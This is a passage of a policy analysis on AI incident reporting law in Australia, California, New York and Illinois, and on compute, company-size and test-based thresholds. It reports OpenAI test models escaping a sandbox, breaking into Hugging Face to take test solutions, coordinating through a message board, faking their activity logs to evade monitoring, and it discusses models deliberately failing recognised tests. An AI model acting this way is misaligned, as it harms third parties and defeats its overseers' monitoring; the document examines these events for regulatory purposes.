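The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a "rapid review" as soon as the story was public. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, describes the event as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task" by a non-public OpenAI model. PM&C wanted recommendations on reporting duties and their thresholds, on when AI firms must notify the government, and on whether existing offences and penalties were a sufficient deterrent. Within a week the government also ordered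 departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but kept the report itself back. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Three of the recommendations, which Bot Mutiny quotes, bear directly on transparency or on the penalties behind it:

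- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them. The model is Australia's existing "limited use" protection, which restricts how the government can use information that organisations share about a cyberattack.
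- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal law reform. One option is an offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

Accepting a recommendation to consider something doesn't commit the government to much. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the proposals create no reporting duty and set no start date.

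The ministers' announcement the same day went further. It described six obligations for AI companies, which the government plans to put in a bill in 2027:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- rapidly notify the Australian government of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
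- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new AI safety regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified testers would come from. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubted that fines could be large enough to bother such wealthy companies and wanted criminal liability for the people in charge.

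The government hasn't settled whom the six obligations will cover. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, writes that they target developers of the most sophisticated models but that the government hasn't set any thresholds. Companies that only deploy AI are not the main target. When asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese again gave no direct answer.

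The recommendations and the announcement also have different triggers. Recommendation 3 refers to what a system does, so a bill based on it could cover an agent that a little-known company built on a cheap model. The six obligations, as Mills describes them, depend on who built the model, which makes them a capability rule. The bill could combine the two by requiring everyone to report an intrusion and only the largest developers to publish frameworks and accept outside tests, but the government has not said whether it will.

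The planned duty is also only to notify the federal government. That would have worked reasonably well in the Medicare case, because the victim was part of the government. If the agent had entered the server of a private pathology company in Perth, OpenAI could have met the obligation by telling the government, and the company would have had to rely on the government to pass that on.

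## California's frontier law and the Hugging Face intrusion

Australia plans to make the most advanced AI developers report incidents to its government. California has required this since January 2026 under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI is a Californian company and the kind of developer the legislature meant the law to cover, but state officials concluded that it didn't have to report the intrusion.

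SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener got through the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the technical means to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September draft, quotes his objection that the earlier bill targeted the most expensive models and ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. Newsom then convened a working group, Wiener based SB 53 on its report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

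### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding good results. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model qualifies even though neither stage exceeds the threshold on its own.

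Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The law adds duties for a "large frontier developer", meaning one with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenues count too, so a conglomerate can't avoid the added duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had crossed the computing threshold. It expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

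SB 53 places no duties on deployers. It does not require a hospital that runs an agent on another company's frontier model to report anything the agent does.

### What the public sees and what the state keeps

The main public document is the "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to reduce the risk. The framework must also cover how the company responds to incidents and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy of the model. The legislature set no standards for any of this. A company picks its own thresholds but must comply with what it published. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

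| Information | Who must give it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Basic transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for that model | Large frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Large frontier developers, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
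| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers, within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

Companies can black out parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

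Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The owner of a system that a model damaged isn't a listed recipient of either the incident reports or the yearly report.

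Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but they apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenues of $300 million must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law, SB 53, against ten principles for governing advanced AI and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely. Publishing safety frameworks still has some effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own published framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it complied.

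### How the definition of an incident shrank

The duty to report depends partly on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

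A "critical safety incident" is any of four kinds of event. Two of them are much narrower than in the July 2025 draft, which an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sets out, and a third gained an extra condition:

| Kind of event | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission | Only if this results in death or bodily injury |
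| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The same |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, causing death, bodily injury or damage to money or property | Only if this causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Only if it does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

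At least one change strengthened the bill, lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from the 100 people set in the July version. But the September analysis lists the removal of events without actual harm among the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The same list includes dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

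Summaries of the bill seem to have left out the narrower wording. According to a press release on the California Senate site, companies would have to report "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", which omits the requirement that the loss of control injure someone.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards, because a model that refused to attack would score misleadingly low, and kept the test environment off the open internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in software connected to that environment and used it to get out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test solutions, broke into its systems and took the solutions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

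An outside review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents discovered a message board other agents had improvised and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided the test could continue.

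Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the public models on its platform. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It also reported the attack to the police but couldn't tell them whose model was responsible.

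OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed passwords to get into four accounts on other services, and that it would notify the owners of those services directly. As in Australia, disclosure to the victims was voluntary.

### The intrusion against each part of the definition

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a state Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His claim is easy to confirm for most of the definition.

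The intruders reached datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, but there is no sign that anyone took the weights of an OpenAI model, and in any case nobody was hurt.

**Catastrophe.** The intrusion closely matches the conduct the law describes, since it was a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and the models had evaded their developer's control. But the harm came nowhere near the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, which is expensive for a company of its size.

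OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the law's definition of loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, and there was none. Under the July draft, financial or property damage would have been enough, and Hugging Face's repair bill might well have qualified.

**Deception.** It is less clear whether this category applies. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique for evading a developer's monitoring. The law excludes tests designed to elicit "this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure attacks on set targets and hadn't asked the models to deceive the company. Mission Local says the reporting duty as a whole covers only incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute applies this exclusion only to deception.

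The remaining condition, added late in the drafting, is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the models were fixated on a narrow goal, getting the answers to a test, and did limited damage. Someone at Hugging Face could reply that hundreds of agents able to find unknown flaws and hide their tracks could do the same to a hospital network or a payment system, so catastrophic risk is clearly higher than people had thought. Both readings are reasonable, but the developer is the first to decide whether the condition is met and has an obvious interest in concluding that it isn't.

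If OpenAI had treated what it discovered on 27 June as reportable deception, the 15-day reporting period would have ended on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The report would have gone to the state in confidence. It might have led an official to ask why the test was still running, but the law wouldn't have required anyone to warn a company at risk of attack by the agents.

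### Two gates

A capability rule requires a report only if two separate tests are met. The law must cover the developer, which in California depends on training compute (the coverage gate). It must also describe the type of event that occurred (the event gate).

SB 53's coverage gate worked as intended. OpenAI's revenues are far above $500 million, outside analysts counted its models over the computing threshold in 2025, and the company accepted that the law applied to it when it told Fortune that it complied. Only the event gate kept OpenAI from having to file a report. It would not have had to file one even if California had lowered the computing threshold tenfold and abolished the revenue threshold.

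Conversely, an incident can fit SB 53's description even though the law doesn't cover the developer. Suppose a small company builds an agent on a cheap model to run infusion pumps, loses control of it, and several patients are injured. The law would not cover the company because it never trained a frontier model. SB 53 encourages voluntary reports about smaller models, but only from frontier developers.

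Of the two gates, the computing threshold is also easier to apply. A developer can count operations before it releases a model, and usually knows in January whether it is covered for the year. But it has to decide whether an event counts in the middle of an emergency, often before anyone knows how much harm was done. Most public debate about frontier laws is about where to set the computing threshold, though applying it caused no difficulty in this case.

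SB 53's updating mechanism has the same emphasis. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The required review does not cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". When Mission Local asked about the law's limits, a spokesperson for Newsom said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is true of the rules on which models and developers are covered, but changing which events count takes a new bill, and there is no official review to prompt one.

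The EU's threshold for reportable incidents is lower than California's because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission thinks OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident. California would presumably not have required a report of that incident or of the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal because, as with the Hugging Face intrusion, neither is known to have injured anyone.

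The other duties in SB 53 depend only on whether the law covers the developer. A large developer has to publish a framework whether or not anything has gone wrong, and it can be fined for violating that framework even if the violation led to no critical safety incident. If OpenAI's framework promised a particular response to an alert like the one in June, the attorney general could compare the promise with what the staff did. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

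### Proposals to change the law

Wiener told Mission Local that the original bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it had "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The September analysis gives this some support. It describes SB 1047's penalties as reaching property damage and the theft of property as well as death and injury, and test answers taken from a company's database could arguably count as stolen property. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, claims more cautiously that mandatory audits would at least have been under way. Wiener was defending his own bill and running for Congress when he spoke, and it's hard to know how a law that never took effect would have worked.

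OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, the law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for actions that could get past an outside organisation's security and "compromise the third party’s confidential information".

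The word "could" extends this wording to near misses, but the wording is still narrow because the models must both get past a security control and put confidential information at risk. The Hugging Face intrusion meets both conditions. OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another, but that probably falls outside the wording because a public wiki holds little confidential information. The hosting company's agent in Tallinn, which changed settings on a logistics company's server, would also fall outside it if the agent read nothing secret there. OpenAI based the wording on the incident it had just had, which is a natural way to draft but can leave out incidents of a different kind.

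The request also would not change who receives disclosures. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants developers to monitor their models more closely but does not ask that they be required to tell the third party.

The request came too late in the year to achieve much quickly, as the legislative session ended with the governor's signing deadline on 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November on implementing SB 53, still lists serious incident reporting among the things California needs to get right.

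### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, Ziosi and colleagues write. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

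The 72-hour deadline is more useful than the 15-day one when an event is plainly reportable, because a state can do more on the third day than on the fifteenth. Neither deadline applies to an event that isn't reportable, so a company that decides an intrusion falls outside the definition owes no report.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators also considered requiring audits but dropped the idea.

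| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Not compared here |
| Independent audits | None required | Not compared here | Every year from 2028 |

A large developer's annual audit takes place whether or not anyone has judged an incident to be serious. An auditor checking whether the company follows its own procedures could ask to see what it did with an alert like OpenAI's, even if the company had concluded that there was nothing to report. But the audit could come eleven months after an intrusion, far too late to help the victim repair a server, and yearly visits will probably miss a good deal of what happens between them.

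### The case for a narrow definition

When asked about the Hugging Face intrusion, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to require a report every time an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident. There are decent reasons not to require one every time.

One reason to define reportable incidents narrowly is the burden on companies. The form is short. Companies give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether they were using the model internally. Most of the work is in deciding what qualifies. If any anomaly might be reportable, engineers have to stop and involve lawyers each time a test behaves oddly. Death and injury are easy to recognise, so a definition based on them gives staff a clear answer in nearly every case.

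Requiring reports even when no one is injured could also produce too many of them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching billions of evaluation and training runs. If one run in a million touched something it shouldn't have (an invented rate), two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports from a single company. Most would concern trivial things, such as an agent trying a password it found on a public page, and a small office would have trouble spotting the serious one. A legislator could reduce the number without requiring an injury, for example by covering only agents that get past an outside organisation's access controls. Based on what OpenAI disclosed in July, that rule would have covered a handful of cases.

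Opponents of broad reporting also worry that reports could reveal sensitive information. The models that escaped had found an unknown flaw in software that other companies also use, and announcing it before the vendor had a fix would have helped criminals. The legislature gave a similar reason for exempting reports from the public records law, saying that publishing them could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a reason to limit who receives reports, which SB 53 already does by keeping them confidential, but it gives little reason to require fewer of them. An office holding many reports on unfixed flaws could still attract attackers, though the state could reduce that risk by letting developers leave out technical details until there is a fix.

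The main drawback of a narrow definition is that it mostly catches events the state would hear about anyway. If an AI system killed 50 people, California would find out without a 15-day report. Reports are most useful for failures that hurt nobody and that only the developer can see, but the law leaves most of these out. This fits poorly with the purpose that Ziosi and colleagues attribute to SB 53, which is to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy.

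Without a legal duty to disclose, the developer sets the terms on which outsiders get evidence. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face intrusion, and they published much that outsiders would not otherwise know. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their study to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated.

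## How a rule could measure capability: compute, company size or tests

A legislator who wants a capability rule can count the operations used in training, go by the size of the company, or test the model. Each method covers different developers and gives them a different way to avoid the law. California's SB 53 clearly covers OpenAI, but it relies on training compute and revenue, which don't always reflect what a model can do.

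### Counting operations

Developers measure their own compute, and they know roughly how many chips they will run and for how long. They can therefore predict before training starts whether the law will apply, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) points out. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of workshops held in 2023, add that very large training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold exempts small firms automatically.

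Lawmakers also had a good technical reason to trust the number. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces it to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computing and data used in pretraining and how well the model predicts. Regulators who knew these inputs could roughly forecast a model's abilities, and only a few companies could afford the inputs.

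Caputo argued in January 2025 that this period might be ending. Leading companies had reportedly found their latest large runs disappointing, and the supply of text was limited. They were getting better results by other means, and three of these weaken compute as a stand-in for capability:

- **Reasoning at run time.** A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times, before it answers. This uses computing after training, which the thresholds ignore. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, but it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.
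- **Distillation.** A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, as Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), notes.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on a narrow task typically takes less than 1% of the computing that pretraining took, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). SB 53 counts it, but such a small addition will rarely push a model over the line, even if it teaches the model something dangerous.

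Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer and samples repeatedly. The second model's training compute would be one hundredth of California's threshold.

Caputo was right about run-time reasoning, but training runs kept growing. Maldonado reports that in February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 operations, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer near the frontier and miss small models that are.

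It can also be unclear which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the run that produces its model, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data, and 1 × 10^25 on a stretch of training that crashed and had to start again. The developer exceeds California's threshold only if both extras count, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan list these two cases among the questions that a statute would have to settle, and they worry that states will settle them differently.

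A rule could also count run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^14 per answer scores 26 + 7 = 33. A model trained with 10^25 operations that uses 10^16 per answer also scores 33, because a hundred times more run-time compute makes up for ten times less training compute. The formula is sensible, but customers often choose how much compute a model uses per answer, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

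Caputo considers having cloud companies report unusually heavy run-time computing use to regulators. That would be more intrusive than counting training operations, because someone would have to find out what the customer was using it for.

Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute threshold. Toner and Fist compare such a threshold to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could similarly find creative ways to account for its computing, or spread a run over many small data centres that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about restraining dangerous AI altogether, says that training thresholds are effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition,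 and distillation and run-time reasoning threaten the second.

Ansari's conclusion seems about right, which is that compute thresholds still work as a first screen but can't do the whole job.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law on the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company calculates this figure once a year from its accounts, and regulators can check it without knowing how the models work.

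One of the three premises of their argument is that many of the risks do not come from any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a capable agent without knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model with it, and the two together could be riskier than either alone. A rule that covers only models above a threshold would miss these risks.

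They also expect the companies at the frontier to change more slowly than their models, and they counted five to ten such firms in the United States. They think the main purpose of regulation at this stage is to find out how large the risks are, so coverage should not depend on the answer. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, which rarely happens to a drug that has already left the factory.

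The same paper criticizes rules based on how people use AI. Its main example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on matters such as employment. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. This is a good objection to making every user of AI write assessments, but a much weaker one to a rule like the one on credit denials, under which a lender only has to send a letter after it refuses somebody.

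A company-based rule makes disclosure more practical because nobody has to decide whether an update makes a model new, as they would if each new model triggered a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, whatever it calls its models. Under such a rule, nobody would have needed to know the training compute of OpenAI's experimental model in the Medicare case.

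Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal shows how hard it is to leave models out of a rule entirely. It puts the duties on covered companies, but one duty is to publish documentation when a company deploys a new model or adds a "substantial and new capability" to an old one, so the rule still requires deciding what counts as new.

The obvious way to avoid a rule based on company size is to split spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as the tests of common control in banking law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenues to prevent it. Whether a rule measures revenue or spending matters more. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing is large by Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, but it would escape the duties that SB 53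 reserves for large developers.

The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities might spread to companies far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen and say they don't have a very good answer. They argue only that the leading firms would still need their own rules. That is probably true, but those rules wouldn't protect people from a small firm's model.

### Testing the model

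A rule could instead depend on how a model performs at dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined the models it covered partly by their performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. But its reporting duties used a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations until officials could write something better.

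An early version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to match one on common benchmarks. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the benchmark clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the two clauses work in opposite directions, since the benchmark clause brought in strong models trained with little computing and the cost clause excluded models that became cheap to train.

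In most cases the developer would be assessing its own models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. The US government has begun to build an alternative. A 2026 executive order sets up a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint for federal law would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate frontier models.

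Keeping the test questions secret is useful because a developer that knows them can train its model on them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing why the rules apply to one model and not another. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports criticism of the government for sharing its framework only with companies.

Tests also pose a timing problem, because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training it but can't test the model until it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Requiring every developer to run the tests would remove that incentive, but it would be expensive, and most models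 would be harmless. Caputo raises the same difficulty about the EU's AI Act and expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than its wording suggests, because officials can use it to decide where to look.

Even a completed test can be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent breaks into a practice server in 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Whether the agent crosses a 50% threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the tester allows, and a real attacker can usually try again. Test scores also differ from performance at real work, which Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* describes as a long-standing problem with benchmarks.

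Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but recognises 12 of those 60 as tests and deliberately fails them. It scores 48 and stays below a threshold of 50. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, although researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary use. A developer could look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a low score would still be weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail on purpose but can't break into a server without the ability to do so.

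### Three systems under three rules

The numbers in this example are invented. A large firm spends $6 billion a year on AI research and trains a flagship model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It then distils the flagship into a small model using 3 × 10^24 operations, including those used to produce the training examples. A start-up that spends $8 million a year downloads an open-weight model, which anybody can copy and run. Another company trained that model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The start-up fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^23 more and connects it to a browser, a code editor and a memory.

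All three systems take the same test of 100 agent tasks, and the test rule applies from a score of 50.

| System | Compute rule: above 10^26 operations | Company rule: above $1 billion a year on AI research | Test rule: at least 50 of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Applies (4 × 10^26) | Applies ($6 billion) | Applies (70) |
| Distilled model | Does not apply (3 × 10^24) | Applies (same firm) | Applies (64) |
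| Start-up's agent | Does not apply (about 6 × 10^25) | Does not apply ($8 million) | Applies (61) |

The test rule looks best in the table because it treats similar abilities alike, but that result depends on somebody having tested the start-up's agent. The model's original developer tested only the bare model, which scored 35, and had no reason to report anything. The tools and repeated attempts added the other 26 points. So the start-up would have to run the test itself, and repeat it whenever it added a tool that might change the score. A company of ten people might not know about this requirement.

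The company rule covers the distilled model only because the firm that made the flagship also made it. If the start-up had distilled the flagship by collecting its answers, neither the company nor the compute rule would cover the resulting model. Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 would cover the open-weight model, but the duties would fall on that model's developer.

Legislators can combine the designs. Toner and Fist say they could set a narrow threshold and add models that meet other criteria, or start with a broad rule and exempt companies that show it shouldn't apply to them. For these three systems, a regulator could use compute and company size to decide who must report regularly, and spend its testing budget on cheap models that many people have started to use as agents. This would still miss some systems, but it wouldn't require every start-up to run a testing laboratory.

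### AI research inside the laboratory

All of these measures are rather indirect, but the use of AI to speed up AI research is the best reason for a law not to wait until a system affects somebody. Suppose a developer's agents write training code, design experiments and choose which results to follow up. This work involves no decision about an identified person and damages no outside organisation's servers. Its effects appear months later in a new model, and by then the company may no longer be able to explain how its agents built it. A rule that applies only once someone is affected could not require disclosure before that point.

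In October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group in Washington, that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. ARI had set out such a scheme in its August blueprint for federal law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) gives three reasons for singling out this use:

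- Automated research could speed up every other danger, and might do so faster than regulators can revise their safety standards.
- People check less of the work as automation grows, so the need for disclosure rises while the time left to set it up shrinks.
- Experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI would lead to runaway progress or stall, and the evidence sits inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

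The scheme adapts the reports that American public companies file with the securities regulator. Developers would report every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. They would report figures an auditor can check, mainly the share of computing that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories. Companies' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, would only supplement these figures. Each filing would also cover human review, including how much of the AI's work people examined and whether they had the time, information and power to stop it.

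Suppose a laboratory's agents use 30% of its research computing in one quarter, and staff examine 2,000 of the agents' 40,000 code changes, or 5%. In the next quarter, the agents use 55% of the computing, and staff examine 1,500 of 150,000 changes, or 1%. Nobody outside the laboratory has been harmed and no test score has changed, but a regulator could see that oversight is weakening and ask what the laboratory plans to do about it.

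The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight and an aggregate government report. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This partly solves the problem with test-based triggers, since a company wouldn't bring itself under the law by looking closely at its own systems. A company could still avoid a filing by deciding that a change wasn't material, much as OpenAI and the state could treat the Hugging Face intrusion as falling outside SB 53. But a jump from 30% to 55% would still appear in the next quarterly report, which would be due anyway.

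Percentages of computing may not be the best measure. Epoch AI proposes listing an AI researcher's tasks in detail and tracking how many of them AI has taken over, which would be closer to what people want to know but harder to audit. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the government to go beyond disclosure by identifying which automated research activities pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies that pass a threshold to move resources into other work.

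SB 53 already requires regular risk summaries for models used internally. ARI's filings would add figures on how much of the research AI does and how much of it people check.

ARI would limit the scheme to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to move eventually to a definition based on capability. That change may be needed sooner than ARI expects. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer whose AI discovers a more efficient design, so that its next model needs far less compute. ARI's scheme would still apply to that developer because of its earlier models, provided it kept spending enough on training. But a new company that obtained the design could build an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations and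 use it to automate its own research, without having to file anything.

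## Automated cars and automated trading: duties already triggered by autonomy

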